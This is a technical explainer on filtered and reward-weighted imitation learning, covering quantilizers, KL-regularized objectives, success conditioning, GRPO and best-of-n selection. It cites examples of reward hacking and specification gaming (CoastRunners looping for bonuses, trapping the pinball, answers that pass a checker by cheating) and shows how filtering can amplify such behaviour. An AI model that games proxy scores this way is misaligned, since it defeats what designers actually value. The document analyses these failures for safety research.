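# Outcome-filtered and reward-weighted imitation as hidden optimization

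## What it means to imitate only the good demonstrations

Outcome-filtered imitation trains an AI model to copy recorded demonstrations of a task, but only those that scored well. Suppose a warehouse company wants a robot arm to pack boxes. It has 1,000 ten-minute recordings of people doing the job with the arm by remote control. Some of these people have done it for years and some started last week. Each recording is scored by the number of items packed. The designer deletes the 900 lowest-scoring recordings and trains a model to reproduce what the people did in the remaining 100.

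The training step is plain copying, and the program that adjusts the model never receives the score. An engineer who got the 100 recordings without knowing their history would run the same program and end up with the same model. Yet the model will probably pack more items than the average person in the original set, because before training began, someone selected recordings with high item counts.

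Filtering can also make a behavior more common even though the designer never asked for it and the training code contains no instruction for it. Suppose that in 20 of the 1,000 recordings the operator tossed fragile goods into the box instead of setting them down. Tossing is fast, so 15 of those 20 recordings land in the best 100. A model that faithfully copies the best 100 would toss goods in 15% of its attempts, compared with 2% for one that copies all 1,000.

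### Copying, and what gets copied

The copying method is behaviour cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents it as ordinary supervised learning, in which one collects demonstrations, chooses a model and a loss function that measures how far the model's actions differ from the demonstrator's, and adjusts the model until the loss is small. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The method's main weakness is covariate shift, in which small errors lead the policy into situations for which it has no demonstrations. According to *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), behaviour cloning nonetheless remains the backbone of modern work on robot manipulation.

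A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, from first action to outcome, such as a single warehouse recording. The base policy is the behaviour of the unfiltered demonstrators, or of a model trained to copy all of it, and is the baseline for measuring how much filtering has changed behaviour. In the warehouse, it is the whole mixture of veterans and beginners. The demonstrators need not be people. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, points out that fitting a policy to recorded actions is still supervised learning when the policy itself produced the recordings.

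*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) applies the same terms to language models: the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the trajectory is the finished answer. Fine-tuning a model on the answers it produced that a checker marked correct is then the same procedure as in the warehouse example.

The number of items packed is a proxy score, the measured outcome the designer uses to keep, drop or weight demonstrations. The true value is what the company cares about, which includes unbroken goods, the right goods in the right box, and probably some things nobody has thought to list. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) illustrates the gap using recordings of humans playing the Atari game Video Pinball. A player can trap the ball between the two upper-right bumpers and nudge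 the table to keep it bouncing there indefinitely, scoring points all the while. Carey took the in-game score as the proxy and defined the true value as that score minus a penalty for time the ball spent between the bumpers. An experimenter can specify the difference in this way, but a warehouse manager mostly can't, because otherwise they would have included it in the score.

### Ways of choosing

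Designers filter demonstrations because even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out, and the source is often mediocre. Filtering is a simple way to do better than the source. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) tested it on a simulated arm that had to lift a cube. The 1,500 trajectories came from half-trained software agents, and only 244 of them succeeded. A network trained to imitate the full set lifted the cube in 46% of attempts, while one trained to imitate only the successes lifted it in 94%. The test used the same score to filter the trajectories and to grade the result, so it shows how much filtering can gain but not what happens when the proxy differs from the true value.

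The simplest rule is a score threshold, such as keeping every recording with at least 40 items packed. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses this as a weight on each data point in the cloning loss, which is one if the outcome meets the threshold and zero if it does not. The designer can instead fix the fraction of recordings to keep, which is the top-fraction rule of the warehouse case. With 1,000 recordings from a good crew, a threshold of 40 items might keep 300, but with 1,000 from a poor crew it might keep only five. A top-tenth rule keeps 100 in both cases, even if all the recordings are bad. *Decision Transformer* (2021) tested the top-fraction rule under the name "percentile behavior cloning", with the caveat that the only way to find the best fraction is to try out the resulting policies.

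Filtering demonstrations by score percentile can keep a larger fraction than intended. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (2020) applied behavioural cloning to *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (2017), about 45 hours of recorded human play across five games. In one game, a cut at the 95th percentile of score left 34 of 667 episodes, or about 5%. In another, the "top 50%" contained 931 of 1,196 episodes, or about 78%, probably because many players had finished with the same score.

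When the outcome is either success or failure, the designer can keep only the successes. Imitating the actions in successful trajectories is called success conditioning. Russo traces it through several fields that use different names for it, including rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning in language models and goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. In robotics, *Quality over Quantity* (2026) removes failed attempts and other poor demonstrations from human recordings before cloning, though it scores demonstrations by how much they are estimated to affect the trained model's errors on a small set of good examples.

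The designer can also keep every demonstration and weight each one by its score, or by some function of its score, which is called reward-weighted regression. If the weights are proportional to the scores, a recording with 60 items packed counts twice as much in training as one with 30. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) expresses language-model fine-tuning in this form, with zero weight for any trajectory whose reward is negative. If the remaining rewards all equal one, the formula reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on a filtered set.

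Finally, the designer can drop whole demonstrators. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected sets of 300 demonstrations, 50 from each of six people: two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. Every demonstration in these sets succeeded, as *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) notes in reusing two of them, so keeping only successes would remove nothing, while dropping the inexperienced people would remove a third. On a task of moving a can between bins, plain cloning from all six people succeeded in 86% of attempts. Success rose to 91% without the two inexperienced people and fell to 83% with only the two experts. These differences are not much larger than the variation between training runs, but a drop with only the experts would be unsurprising, since a stricter rule leaves less data to learn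 from.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had described something very like the top-fraction rule while looking for an alternative to agents that maximize a goal outright, such as a system told to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her proposed quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* summarizes, starts with a distribution over actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q. *Quantilization*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists her first post on the idea under September 2015 and describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

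Filtered cloning comes close to building a quantilizer. Carey made the link explicit by having the agent rank the demonstrations by proxy score and imitate the top fraction q. Under the base policy, each of the 1,000 warehouse recordings has probability 1/1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 divides the probability of each recording in the top tenth by 0.1 and sets the rest to zero, so each of the 100 highest-scoring recordings gets probability 1/100. A policy that imitates the filtered set perfectly has the same distribution, since it also reproduces each of those 100 recordings with probability 1/100 and none of the others. With q = 1 the quantilizer is a pure imitator, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches an agent that always takes the best-scoring action the demonstrators ever took.

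That argument assumes perfect imitation, but as Carey notes, a real learner has only a sample from the base policy and fits the filtered distribution only approximately. Taylor's quantilizer also ranks actions by their expected utility, whereas a recording has a single score, so a clumsy operator who got an easy batch of goods may outrank a better one. According to Russo, selecting on outcomes favors both good actions and "lucky draws" from the environment, but the imitator can repeat only the actions. This problem with luck doesn't arise in text generation, because the next state is just the old text with one more token.

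### How far the copy has moved

Comparing selection rules requires a measure of how far the new policy is from the base policy. Suppose an operator can put an item into a box by placing it, dropping it from a low height, or tossing it. These methods pack one, two and four items respectively in the same time, and the proxy score counts the items packed.

| | Base policy | Keep the top half | Weight by score | Always toss |
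|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Drop | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Toss | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Density ratio for tossing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| KL divergence from base | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1/4 bit | 2 bits |

The density ratio is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. Keeping the top half raises the probability of tossing from 1/4 to 1/2, so the ratio for tossing is 2. Weighting by score instead gives ratios of 1/2 for placing, 1 for dropping and 2 for tossing.

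KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence condenses these ratios into one number. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) writes it as the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the density ratio. The unit is the bit for logarithms to base 2 and the nat, about 1.44 bits, for natural logarithms. For weighting by score, the terms are 1/4 × (−1) for placing, 1/4 × 0 for dropping and 1/2 × 1 for tossing, which add up to 1/4 bit. Keeping the better half of the base policy gives a divergence of one bit, and keeping the best quarter gives two. In the warehouse, every surviving recording has a density ratio of 10, so the filter produces a divergence of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

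Keeping the top half and weighting by score both double the chance of a toss, although one produces four times as much KL divergence, measured in bits, as the other. KL divergence is an average, so it can be modest even when the probability of a worrying action changes a lot. It is infinite if the new policy takes an action outside the base policy's support, which is the set of behaviours with probability above zero. Exact imitation of a filtered set can never do this, because it reproduces only trajectories that a demonstrator produced.

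### Between imitation and optimization

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) proved in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that, for one cautious kind of imitation learner, if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability is bounded with the imitator in charge. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter defend the broader view that even a very advanced imitator of humans would be unlikely to cause human extinction.

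Direct optimization of a proxy score has a worse record. Carey recalls a system trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that raised its score by circling through one spot for a bonus instead of finishing the race, and simulated walkers that were rewarded for speed and grew long legs and fell over. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy score in a way the designers did not want. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes as using a metric to improve a system until further optimization is useless or harmful. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), even a reward that only rarely departs from the designers' true utility can still lead to very bad outcomes. A common countermeasure is KL-regularized reward maximization, which maximizes the expected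 score minus a penalty for KL divergence from a trusted base policy.

Filtered imitation shares features with both plain imitation and optimization. An exact copy of filtered human races circles for the bonus only if some human player did, a protection that a free optimizer lacks. But if a few players did circle, and circling scored well, filtering makes circling more common. An exact quantilizer can make a behavior at most 1/q times as common, so the top-tenth rule can make tossing fragile goods at most ten times as common. Whether that increase is tolerable depends on what the demonstrators were doing before the filter was applied. The strength of the filtering also matters. Keeping the better half of the data is much closer to plain imitation than keeping the best thousandth, or than filtering, retraining, collecting new attempts from the trained model and filtering again.

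The questions to ask about any such training scheme are what quantity the selection maximizes, how strongly it does so, and how much of the safety case for plain imitation remains. Theory can answer these exactly, but only for idealized learners. Russo, for instance, proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, but the theorem assumes perfect copying and counts as success whatever the designer measured. Experiments don't require perfect copying. A researcher who has written down the true value, as with the pinball bumpers, can tighten the filter step by step and track both the measured score and the true value, though only for a gap between them that the researcher chose. Observing deployed systems is the only way to learn which filters developers use and on what scale, but it gives weaker evidence about causes, because a published training recipe doesn't show how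 the same model would have behaved without the filter.

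## Theory: what filtered imitation maximizes

Filtered imitation raises the score even though its training program only copies. A theory of it should explain what objective the filter and the program together maximize, and what keeps the policy from going all the way to the highest-scoring behaviour. Work in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a policy learns from rewards, has produced several exact answers, all of which use the proxy score as the reward.

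### A lower bound on expected reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize J, the average reward of the trajectories that the policy itself produces. Qin and Springenberg (2025) show in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that copying the successful trajectories maximizes a lower bound on J. Let b(τ) be the probability that the base policy produces the trajectory τ, and let p(τ) be the probability that the policy in training produces it. The reward R(τ) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

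The designer has trajectories only from the base policy, so the derivation starts by rewriting J as an average over those. This step, importance weighting, multiplies each reward by the density ratio u(τ) = p(τ)/b(τ):

J = E_b[u(τ) R(τ)]

Here E_b means the average over trajectories from the base policy, and the equation requires the trained policy to stay within the base policy's support. The next step uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which holds for every positive u:

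J ≥ E_b[R(τ) (1 + log p(τ) − log b(τ))]

Only log p(τ) depends on the policy in training. Failures have zero reward and drop out of the average, which leaves

J ≥ c × (average of log p(τ) over the successes) + a constant

where c is the base policy's success rate. Behaviour cloning on the successes maximizes the average in brackets, and so raises a floor under J.

With graded rewards, the same argument gives an average of R(τ) log p(τ), which is the objective of reward-weighted regression. Negative rewards break the argument, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. They also cause trouble in training, because the objective can increase without limit as a negatively weighted trajectory becomes less likely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* points out that removing such trajectories gives the objective an upper limit.

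The bound is exact at the start of training, when the two policies are the same and u = 1 everywhere. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) stress in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that equality holds only there, so the bound loosens as the policy changes. Suppose a language model answers a question correctly in 10% of its attempts, and then learns to reproduce its correct answers perfectly. Each of those answers now has a density ratio of 10 and the success rate is 100%, but the bound guarantees only 0.1 × (1 + log 10), or about 33%. If the model had started at 50%, the bound would guarantee about 85%.

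A loose bound can also reach its maximum at a different policy than J does. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with a bandit, a problem in which an agent makes a single choice among several "arms", each with its own chance of giving a reward. The left arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right arm always does. The base policy picks each arm equally often, so its average reward is 3/4. Filtering deletes the failures, which all came from the left arm, and leaves twice as many right pulls as left pulls. A policy that copies this filtered data perfectly pulls right two-thirds of the time and averages 5/6, while always pulling right would average 1.

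Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to successes that are more likely under the trained policy than under the base policy, and by updating these weights during training. In the bandit, the reweighted learner ends up always pulling right. They also used this reweighting to fine-tune a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on about 1,000 worked solutions. The model solved 66.7% of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, compared with 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30.

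The bound's looseness also keeps the policy near the demonstrations, so tightening the bound lets the policy drift. Zhu and colleagues analyze a method called Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which weights each demonstration by the model's current probability of producing it. This tightens the bound but creates a feedback loop in which the model concentrates on an ever smaller part of the data. A LLaMA-2-7B model trained this way on 10,000 medical questions averaged 29.2% on medical tests, below both the original model (31.4%) and plain fine-tuning (33.4%). With a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point, the same method reached 42.0%.

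### Exponential weights and the KL penalty

The lower bound is much older than language models. In 1997 Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton applied expectation-maximization to reinforcement learning. This statistical method alternates between estimating something unobserved and refitting a model to the estimate. In their version, one step weights recorded behaviour by its reward and the other refits the policy to the weighted records. Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal brought the idea to robot control in 2007 as reward-weighted regression.

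Many later methods weight behaviour by the exponential of a score. One of them, advantage-weighted regression, uses an action's advantage, meaning how much better it does than the base policy's average in the same situation. The exponential links weighted imitation exactly to KL-regularized reward maximization, whose objective is

G(p) = E_p[R(τ)] − β KL(p‖b)

The number β, the temperature, sets the price of moving away from the base policy. To find the best policy, define a target

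p\*(τ) = b(τ) exp(R(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for R(τ) and substituting the result into the objective gives

G(p) = β log Z − β KL(p‖p\*)

The first term is fixed. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so p\* is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for whole trajectories.

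Suppose a designer weights each base demonstration by exp(R(τ)/β) and trains by imitation. This training maximizes E_b[exp(R(τ)/β) log p(τ)], which equals Z times the average of log p(τ) over trajectories from p\*. That is behaviour cloning with p\* as the demonstrator, so a perfect cloner learns p\*.

In the earlier table, the box-packing operator packs one item by placing, two by dropping and four by tossing, with base probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the objective subtracts one item for each bit of KL divergence, the exponential weight is 2 to the power of the score, so the three methods get weights of 2, 4 and 16. Multiplying these by the base probabilities gives 1, 1 and 4, which normalize to new probabilities of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

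| Policy | Expected items | KL divergence (bits) | Items minus bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy everything | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Keep the top half | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight by score | 2.75 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Weight by 2 to the power of the score | 3.17 | 0.58 | 2.58 |
| Always toss | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With that penalty per bit, no policy can score above 2.58 in the last column. If the penalty is only half an item per bit, the best policy tosses 91% of the time.

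In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for p\* as Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and p\* is the posterior. They argue that the KL penalty makes this kind of training work. Without it, the best policy is to produce the single highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse. A yes-or-no filter fits the same scheme. If a chatbot must never curse, the posterior gives zero probability to every text with a curse in it and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

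Imitation and KL-regularized reward maximization have the same optimum, p\*, but their equivalence is limited because imitation minimizes KL(p\*‖p) and reward maximization minimizes KL(p‖p\*). A model that can't represent p\* exactly will therefore learn a different distribution under each objective. Imitation penalizes it most for giving low probability to outputs that are common under p\*, whereas reward maximization penalizes it most for giving high probability to outputs that are rare under p\*.

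The other limit is that the proof assumes the policy controls the whole trajectory, so it doesn't cover outcomes that depend partly on luck. Suppose a bandit has two arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the base policy picks them equally often. Exponential weights on the recorded successes and failures never raise the better arm's share above 50.5%, however low the temperature. KL-regularized reward maximization would choose that arm almost every time at a low enough temperature. To get the same result by imitation, a designer has to weight each action by its estimated average outcome rather than by the outcome of a single attempt.

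### Success conditioning as a trust-region problem

Success conditioning has no temperature to set. Russo asked what optimization problem it solves, if any. For a situation s, let V(s) be the base policy's probability of eventual success, and let Q(s, a) be that probability if the policy first takes action a and then continues as usual. By Bayes' rule, the success-conditioned policy takes action a with probability

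b(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

An action that succeeds 20% more often than average therefore becomes 20% more likely.

From this formula, Russo shows that three quantities are equal: how much the policy changes, how much the choice of action matters, and how much the policy improves. Chi-squared divergence measures the change as the variance, under the base policy, of the density ratio Q/V. Russo calls this variance the action-influence because it is large only when different actions have very different chances of success. The relative improvement is the proportional gain in success probability from taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the base policy. It equals the base policy's average of (Q/V)², minus 1, which is also the variance of Q/V because Q/V averages 1.

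The identity leads to Russo's main theorem, that success conditioning exactly solves a trust-region problem. In such a problem, a policy is improved as much as possible while limiting how far it may move. Here the limit is on chi-squared divergence, and the data determine the size of that limit, which is the action-influence averaged over the situations that successful trajectories visit. No other policy within the limit has a larger first-order improvement, meaning the gain from better actions in the situations that the base policy already reaches.

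The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The first-order improvement is proportional to the average product of two factors, the density ratio minus 1 and Q/V minus 1. The chi-squared limit caps the average square of the first factor, so the average product is largest when the two factors are proportional. Under success conditioning, they are equal. Russo also proves that the actual success rate from any situation rises by a proportion at least as large as the action-influence.

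Russo uses the bandit with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505 to show how small this gain can be. A base policy that picks each arm half the time succeeds at a rate of 0.5. The better arm accounts for 50.5% of the successes, so the success-conditioned policy picks it 50.5% of the time and succeeds at a rate of 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. The relative improvement, the chi-squared divergence and the action-influence all equal 0.0001. Always choosing the better arm would give 0.505, so the method closes 1% of the gap. The arms differ far more in Qin and Springenberg's bandit, where the action-influence is 1/9 and the success rate rises by a ninth, from 3/4 to 5/6.

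Russo concludes that exact success conditioning can fail only by hardly changing the policy. A designer can detect this by computing the chi-squared divergence from the two policies and the successful trajectories already collected, without running or labeling new attempts. Real training copies imperfectly, though. For text generation, Russo bounds the resulting error in the success rate by √(Δ/2), where Δ is the excess copying loss over a whole answer, in nats. An excess of 0.02 nats allows an error of up to ten percentage points, which is 2,000 times the gain in the two-armed bandit.

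Russo shows that when the filter's label is a proxy, the first-order effect of filtering on the true objective depends on the correlation, across the base policy's actions, between an action's advantage on the proxy and its advantage on the true objective. If the correlation is negative, filtering makes performance on the true objective worse. The effect is larger in either direction when the proxy separates the actions more sharply.

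### Same score, different limits

Hard filtering and exponential weighting coincide in one case, when a language model's answers are either right or wrong and the temperature β approaches zero. Exponential weighting gives each right answer a weight of exp(1/β) and each wrong answer a weight of 1, so in this limit the wrong answers' share vanishes and only the filtered distribution remains. At any temperature above zero, the weighted distribution still includes some wrong answers that a hard filter would remove.

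With graded scores, the methods are similar but not equivalent. Filtering with a fixed threshold maximizes the chance of passing it and ignores differences in score above it. In the packing example, a filter that requires at least two items treats dropping and tossing alike, although tossing packs twice as many.

Weighting in proportion to the score does take those differences into account, and Russo's theorem covers it too, because one can rescale the scores to lie between zero and one and treat each as a probability of success. In the packing example, the action-influence is then 0.375, and the expected number of items rises by exactly 37.5%, from 2 to 2.75. This is the highest expected number possible for a chi-squared divergence of 0.375. The policy's KL divergence is 0.25 bits, and an exponential rule with the same KL divergence packs slightly more, about 2.76 items, but has a higher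 chi-squared divergence, about 0.39.

Using a chi-squared limit instead of a KL limit makes almost no difference here, because every action is fairly common under the base policy. The choice matters much more for rare actions, which the chi-squared limit restricts more severely.

### The first step is a policy gradient

Filtered imitation also has a direct link to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. In REINFORCE, the current policy produces trajectories, and the program then adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Because the gradient of p(τ) equals p(τ) times the gradient of log p(τ), that direction is

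gradient of J = E_p[R(τ) × gradient of log p(τ)]

When rewards are 0 or 1, the gradient of expected reward is the success rate multiplied by the average gradient of log p(τ) over the successes. Cloning the successes follows that same average, so if the current policy produced them, the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in length. The lower bound gives the same result because 1 + log u and u have the same value and slope at u = 1.

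Russo's proof covers only the first step. After that step, the policy has changed, but the stored successes still come from the older version. REINFORCE collects new trajectories, while cloning continues towards the fixed success-conditioned target. In Qin and Springenberg's bandit, cloning stops when the policy pulls right two-thirds of the time, but REINFORCE keeps moving towards always pulling right.

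The match also depends on who produced the demonstrations. According to *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), imitating someone else's demonstrations is still a kind of policy gradient, but each demonstration gets an extra weight of one divided by the model's probability of producing it. An expert answer that the model would give once in 1,000 attempts thus gets a weight of 1,000. The paper identifies this weight as a key reason why imitation generalizes less well than reinforcement learning.

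A model usually trains on many questions at once, so the difference in length between the updates affects what training maximizes. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, calculate what several methods maximize when answers are either right or wrong. Pooling all the correct answers, so that easy questions supply more of them, gives the REINFORCE update, which raises the average success rate. Sampling until each question has the same number of correct answers gives an update that raises the average logarithm of the success rate.

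The logarithm gives hard questions far more weight than REINFORCE does. If the model gets one question right 1% of the time and another half the time, a small rise in the success rate on the harder question counts 50 times as much under the logarithm as an equal rise on the easier one. Under REINFORCE, the two rises count equally. The extra weight could be a problem when the few passing answers to a hard question pass by cheating, because a filter that evens out the number of answers per question would give those answers too much influence. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain success rate. They add that a flexible enough model would reach the same maximum either way, with all its probability on answers that pass.

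### How close GRPO comes to filtering

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of answers to each question. It weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Davis and Recht find that an idealized version of GRPO maximizes the arcsine of the square root of the success rate. A small rise on the 1% question would then count about five times as much as the same rise on the 50% question, a larger ratio than under REINFORCE but a smaller one than under the logarithm.

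Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO reduces to repeated filtered fine-tuning. They assume that a checker marks each complete answer right or wrong and that every token in an answer gets equal credit. They also drop GRPO's KL penalty and assume that the policy changes too little in each update to trigger clipping, which limits how much any one update can exploit a change in probability. Under these assumptions, GRPO's objective becomes weighted imitation, with positive weights on correct answers and negative weights on wrong ones.

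GRPO's negative weights train the model away from failures, whereas ordinary filtering only deletes them. The variant of filtered fine-tuning that Samineni and colleagues found comparable to GRPO on mathematics and number puzzles also used wrong answers. In practice, however, using failures may make little difference. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training only on correct samples was competitive with GRPO. They traced GRPO's main advantage to discarding questions that the model got entirely wrong. A success filter also discards these questions, because they have no correct answers to keep.

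Samineni and colleagues also found that GRPO favors longer wrong answers, even though the checker doesn't reward length. GRPO divides an answer's weight by its length, so each token in a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than each token in a short one. They argue that this even spreading of credit, more than improved reasoning, explains why answers grow longer during training. What a scheme optimizes therefore depends on how it distributes the reward as well as on the reward itself.

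### When imitating successes makes a policy worse

Russo's guarantee of improvement appears to contradict an earlier paper, *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022), which proved that a common form of success imitation can lower performance, and that repeating it can lower performance further. The methods studied in that paper train one policy for many goals. Each attempt is labeled with the goal it reached, and the policy is trained to imitate the attempt's actions when given that goal.

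Eysenbach and colleagues break the procedure into two steps. The first averages the behaviour from all goals, and the second raises the probability of actions that tend to reach the requested goal. The second step always helps, but sometimes not enough to make up for the harm done by the averaging. In their simplest example, with two tasks and a single decision, the new policies earned about 13% less than the old ones.

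A robot that flicks parcels into a left or a right chute shows how this happens. A left flick lands in the left chute 60% of the time, and a right flick lands in the right chute 60% of the time. The robot gets equal numbers of requests for each side and flicks towards the requested side 90% of the time, so it succeeds 58% of the time. Suppose we pool all the attempts and keep those that ended in the left chute, whatever the request was. Left flicks make up 60% of them. A robot that imitates these attempts when asked for the left chute will succeed only 52% of the time.

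Russo replies that these failures arise because the success criterion differs from the objective used to judge the policy. When the two match, success conditioning improves the policy cautiously. In the chute example, the designer can make them match by keeping only the parcels that landed on the requested side and letting the model condition on the request. Left flicks then make up 93% of the successful attempts at the left chute, and imitating those attempts raises the success rate from 58% to 58.6%.

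The two results are consistent because they measure improvement from different starting points. Even the bad policy, at 52%, beats the pooled behaviour, which puts a parcel in the left chute half the time. It is worse only than the robot's earlier behaviour for that request. Eysenbach and colleagues also show that the averaging step disappears when the data come from pursuing a single goal, and that the method then reduces to Dayan and Hinton's expectation-maximization approach, which improves the policy.

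The averaging does more harm on some datasets than on others. Eysenbach and colleagues tested a corrected method, which divides out the average behaviour, on five simulated control tasks. Its median improvement over the standard method was only 3% on the original tasks, but 62% when some goals were much more common than others, and 149% when the data contained some actions more often than others. Warehouse recordings could have the same problem if operators were sometimes told to pack quickly and sometimes carefully, and nobody recorded which instruction applied.

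## Theory: how much optimization each filtering rule applies

A designer who filters demonstrations chooses a rule and a setting, such as keeping the top tenth of recordings or the best of ten samples. This choice determines how far the selected data differ from the base policy. That difference measures how much optimization the rule applies to the data, and the designer can often calculate it before training. The trained policy may differ from the base policy by less than this or, in some tasks, by more.

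### The formulas

KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and the largest density ratio each measure how far a rule shifts the data distribution. The chi-squared divergence is easy to calculate because it equals the average density ratio over the selected data minus one.

If a rule keeps the top fraction q, every surviving attempt has a density ratio of 1/q. The KL divergence is therefore ln(1/q) and the chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1. Keeping only successes is the same kind of filter, with the base policy's success rate p in place of q.

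Ties complicate the top-fraction rule. In Carey's definition of the quantilizer, the attempt at the cutoff gets the probability left over from the attempts ranked above it, which preserves the cap of 1/q. Keeping every tied attempt instead weakens the filter. In the video-game data, a "top 50%" cut kept 78% of the episodes, so it applied 0.36 bits of optimization instead of 1.

For best-of-n, let u be the share of base attempts that score below a given attempt, and assume that no two attempts tie. The attempt is selected if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1). It could be any of the n samples, so its density ratio is n × u^(n−1). Averaging this ratio and its logarithm over the selected attempts gives the formulas in the table.

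Under linear weighting, an attempt's ratio is its score divided by the mean score m. If the scores have standard deviation s, the variance of that ratio is (s/m)², the score's squared coefficient of variation. Under exponential weighting, the ratio is exp(R/β)/Z, where Z is the base policy's average of exp(R/β). In the table, Z₂ is the same average with β halved.

| Rule | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Largest density ratio |
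|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top fraction q | ln(1/q) | 1/q − 1 | 1/q |
| Keep successes, at success rate p | ln(1/p) | 1/p − 1 | 1/p |
| Best-of-n, continuous scores | ln n − (n−1)/n | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | n |
| Weight by score | base average of (R/m) ln(R/m) | (s/m)² | highest score / m |
| Weight by exp(R/β) | (new mean score)/β − ln Z | Z₂/Z² − 1 | exp(highest score/β)/Z |

Top-fraction filtering and best-of-n depend only on the order of the scores, but linear weighting also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose operators pack 40 items on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and nobody packs fewer than 30. Weighting by items packed gives a chi-squared divergence of 1/16. If the company counts only the items beyond the first 30, the mean falls to 10 and the divergence rises to 1, although the ranking of the recordings is the same. Such a shift doesn't affect exponential weighting,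 because the constant cancels in Z, but exponential weighting does depend on the temperature. With normally distributed scores, halving the temperature quadruples the KL divergence.

### Equal caps, unequal divergences

Keeping the top tenth of samples and taking the best of ten both cap the density ratio at 10, but best-of-10 changes the distribution less. Its KL divergence is 2.02 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for the top tenth, and its chi-squared divergence is about 4.3, compared with 9. This is because its density ratio rises gradually, from 0.02 at the median to 3.9 at the 90th percentile, and gets close to 10 only at the very top. About 35% of the samples it selects fall outside the top tenth. For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n is about one nat, or 1.44 bits, below that of keeping the top 1/n.

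Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, bounds several other measures of how far best-of-n moves from the base policy. One is total variation distance, the share of probability that shifts from some behaviours to others. It is at most 70% for best-of-10, whereas it is 90% for the top tenth. Another is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the base policy instead of the new one. It is at most 6.7 nats for best-of-10 but infinite for the top tenth, because a hard filter removes most of the base behaviour outright, while best-of-n only makes it rarer.

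A designer with a fixed set of recordings can reproduce best-of-n by weighting each recording by its percentile rank raised to the power n − 1. Weighting by the rank itself is therefore equivalent to best-of-2, which applies 0.28 bits of optimization. Keeping only the better half applies 1 bit, although both rules at most double any recording's probability.

Since u^(n−1) is the exponential of (n−1) ln u, best-of-n is also a form of exponential weighting, with the logarithm of the percentile rank as the score. It usually only approximates exponential weighting of the original score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for continuous scores, best-of-n and exponential weighting of the original score coincide only if the scores have a maximum and thin out exponentially below it. They also show that, in a model where the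 reward adds up over neighbouring pieces of text, the gap per token vanishes for very long texts, but n has to grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens would need about 22,000 samples.

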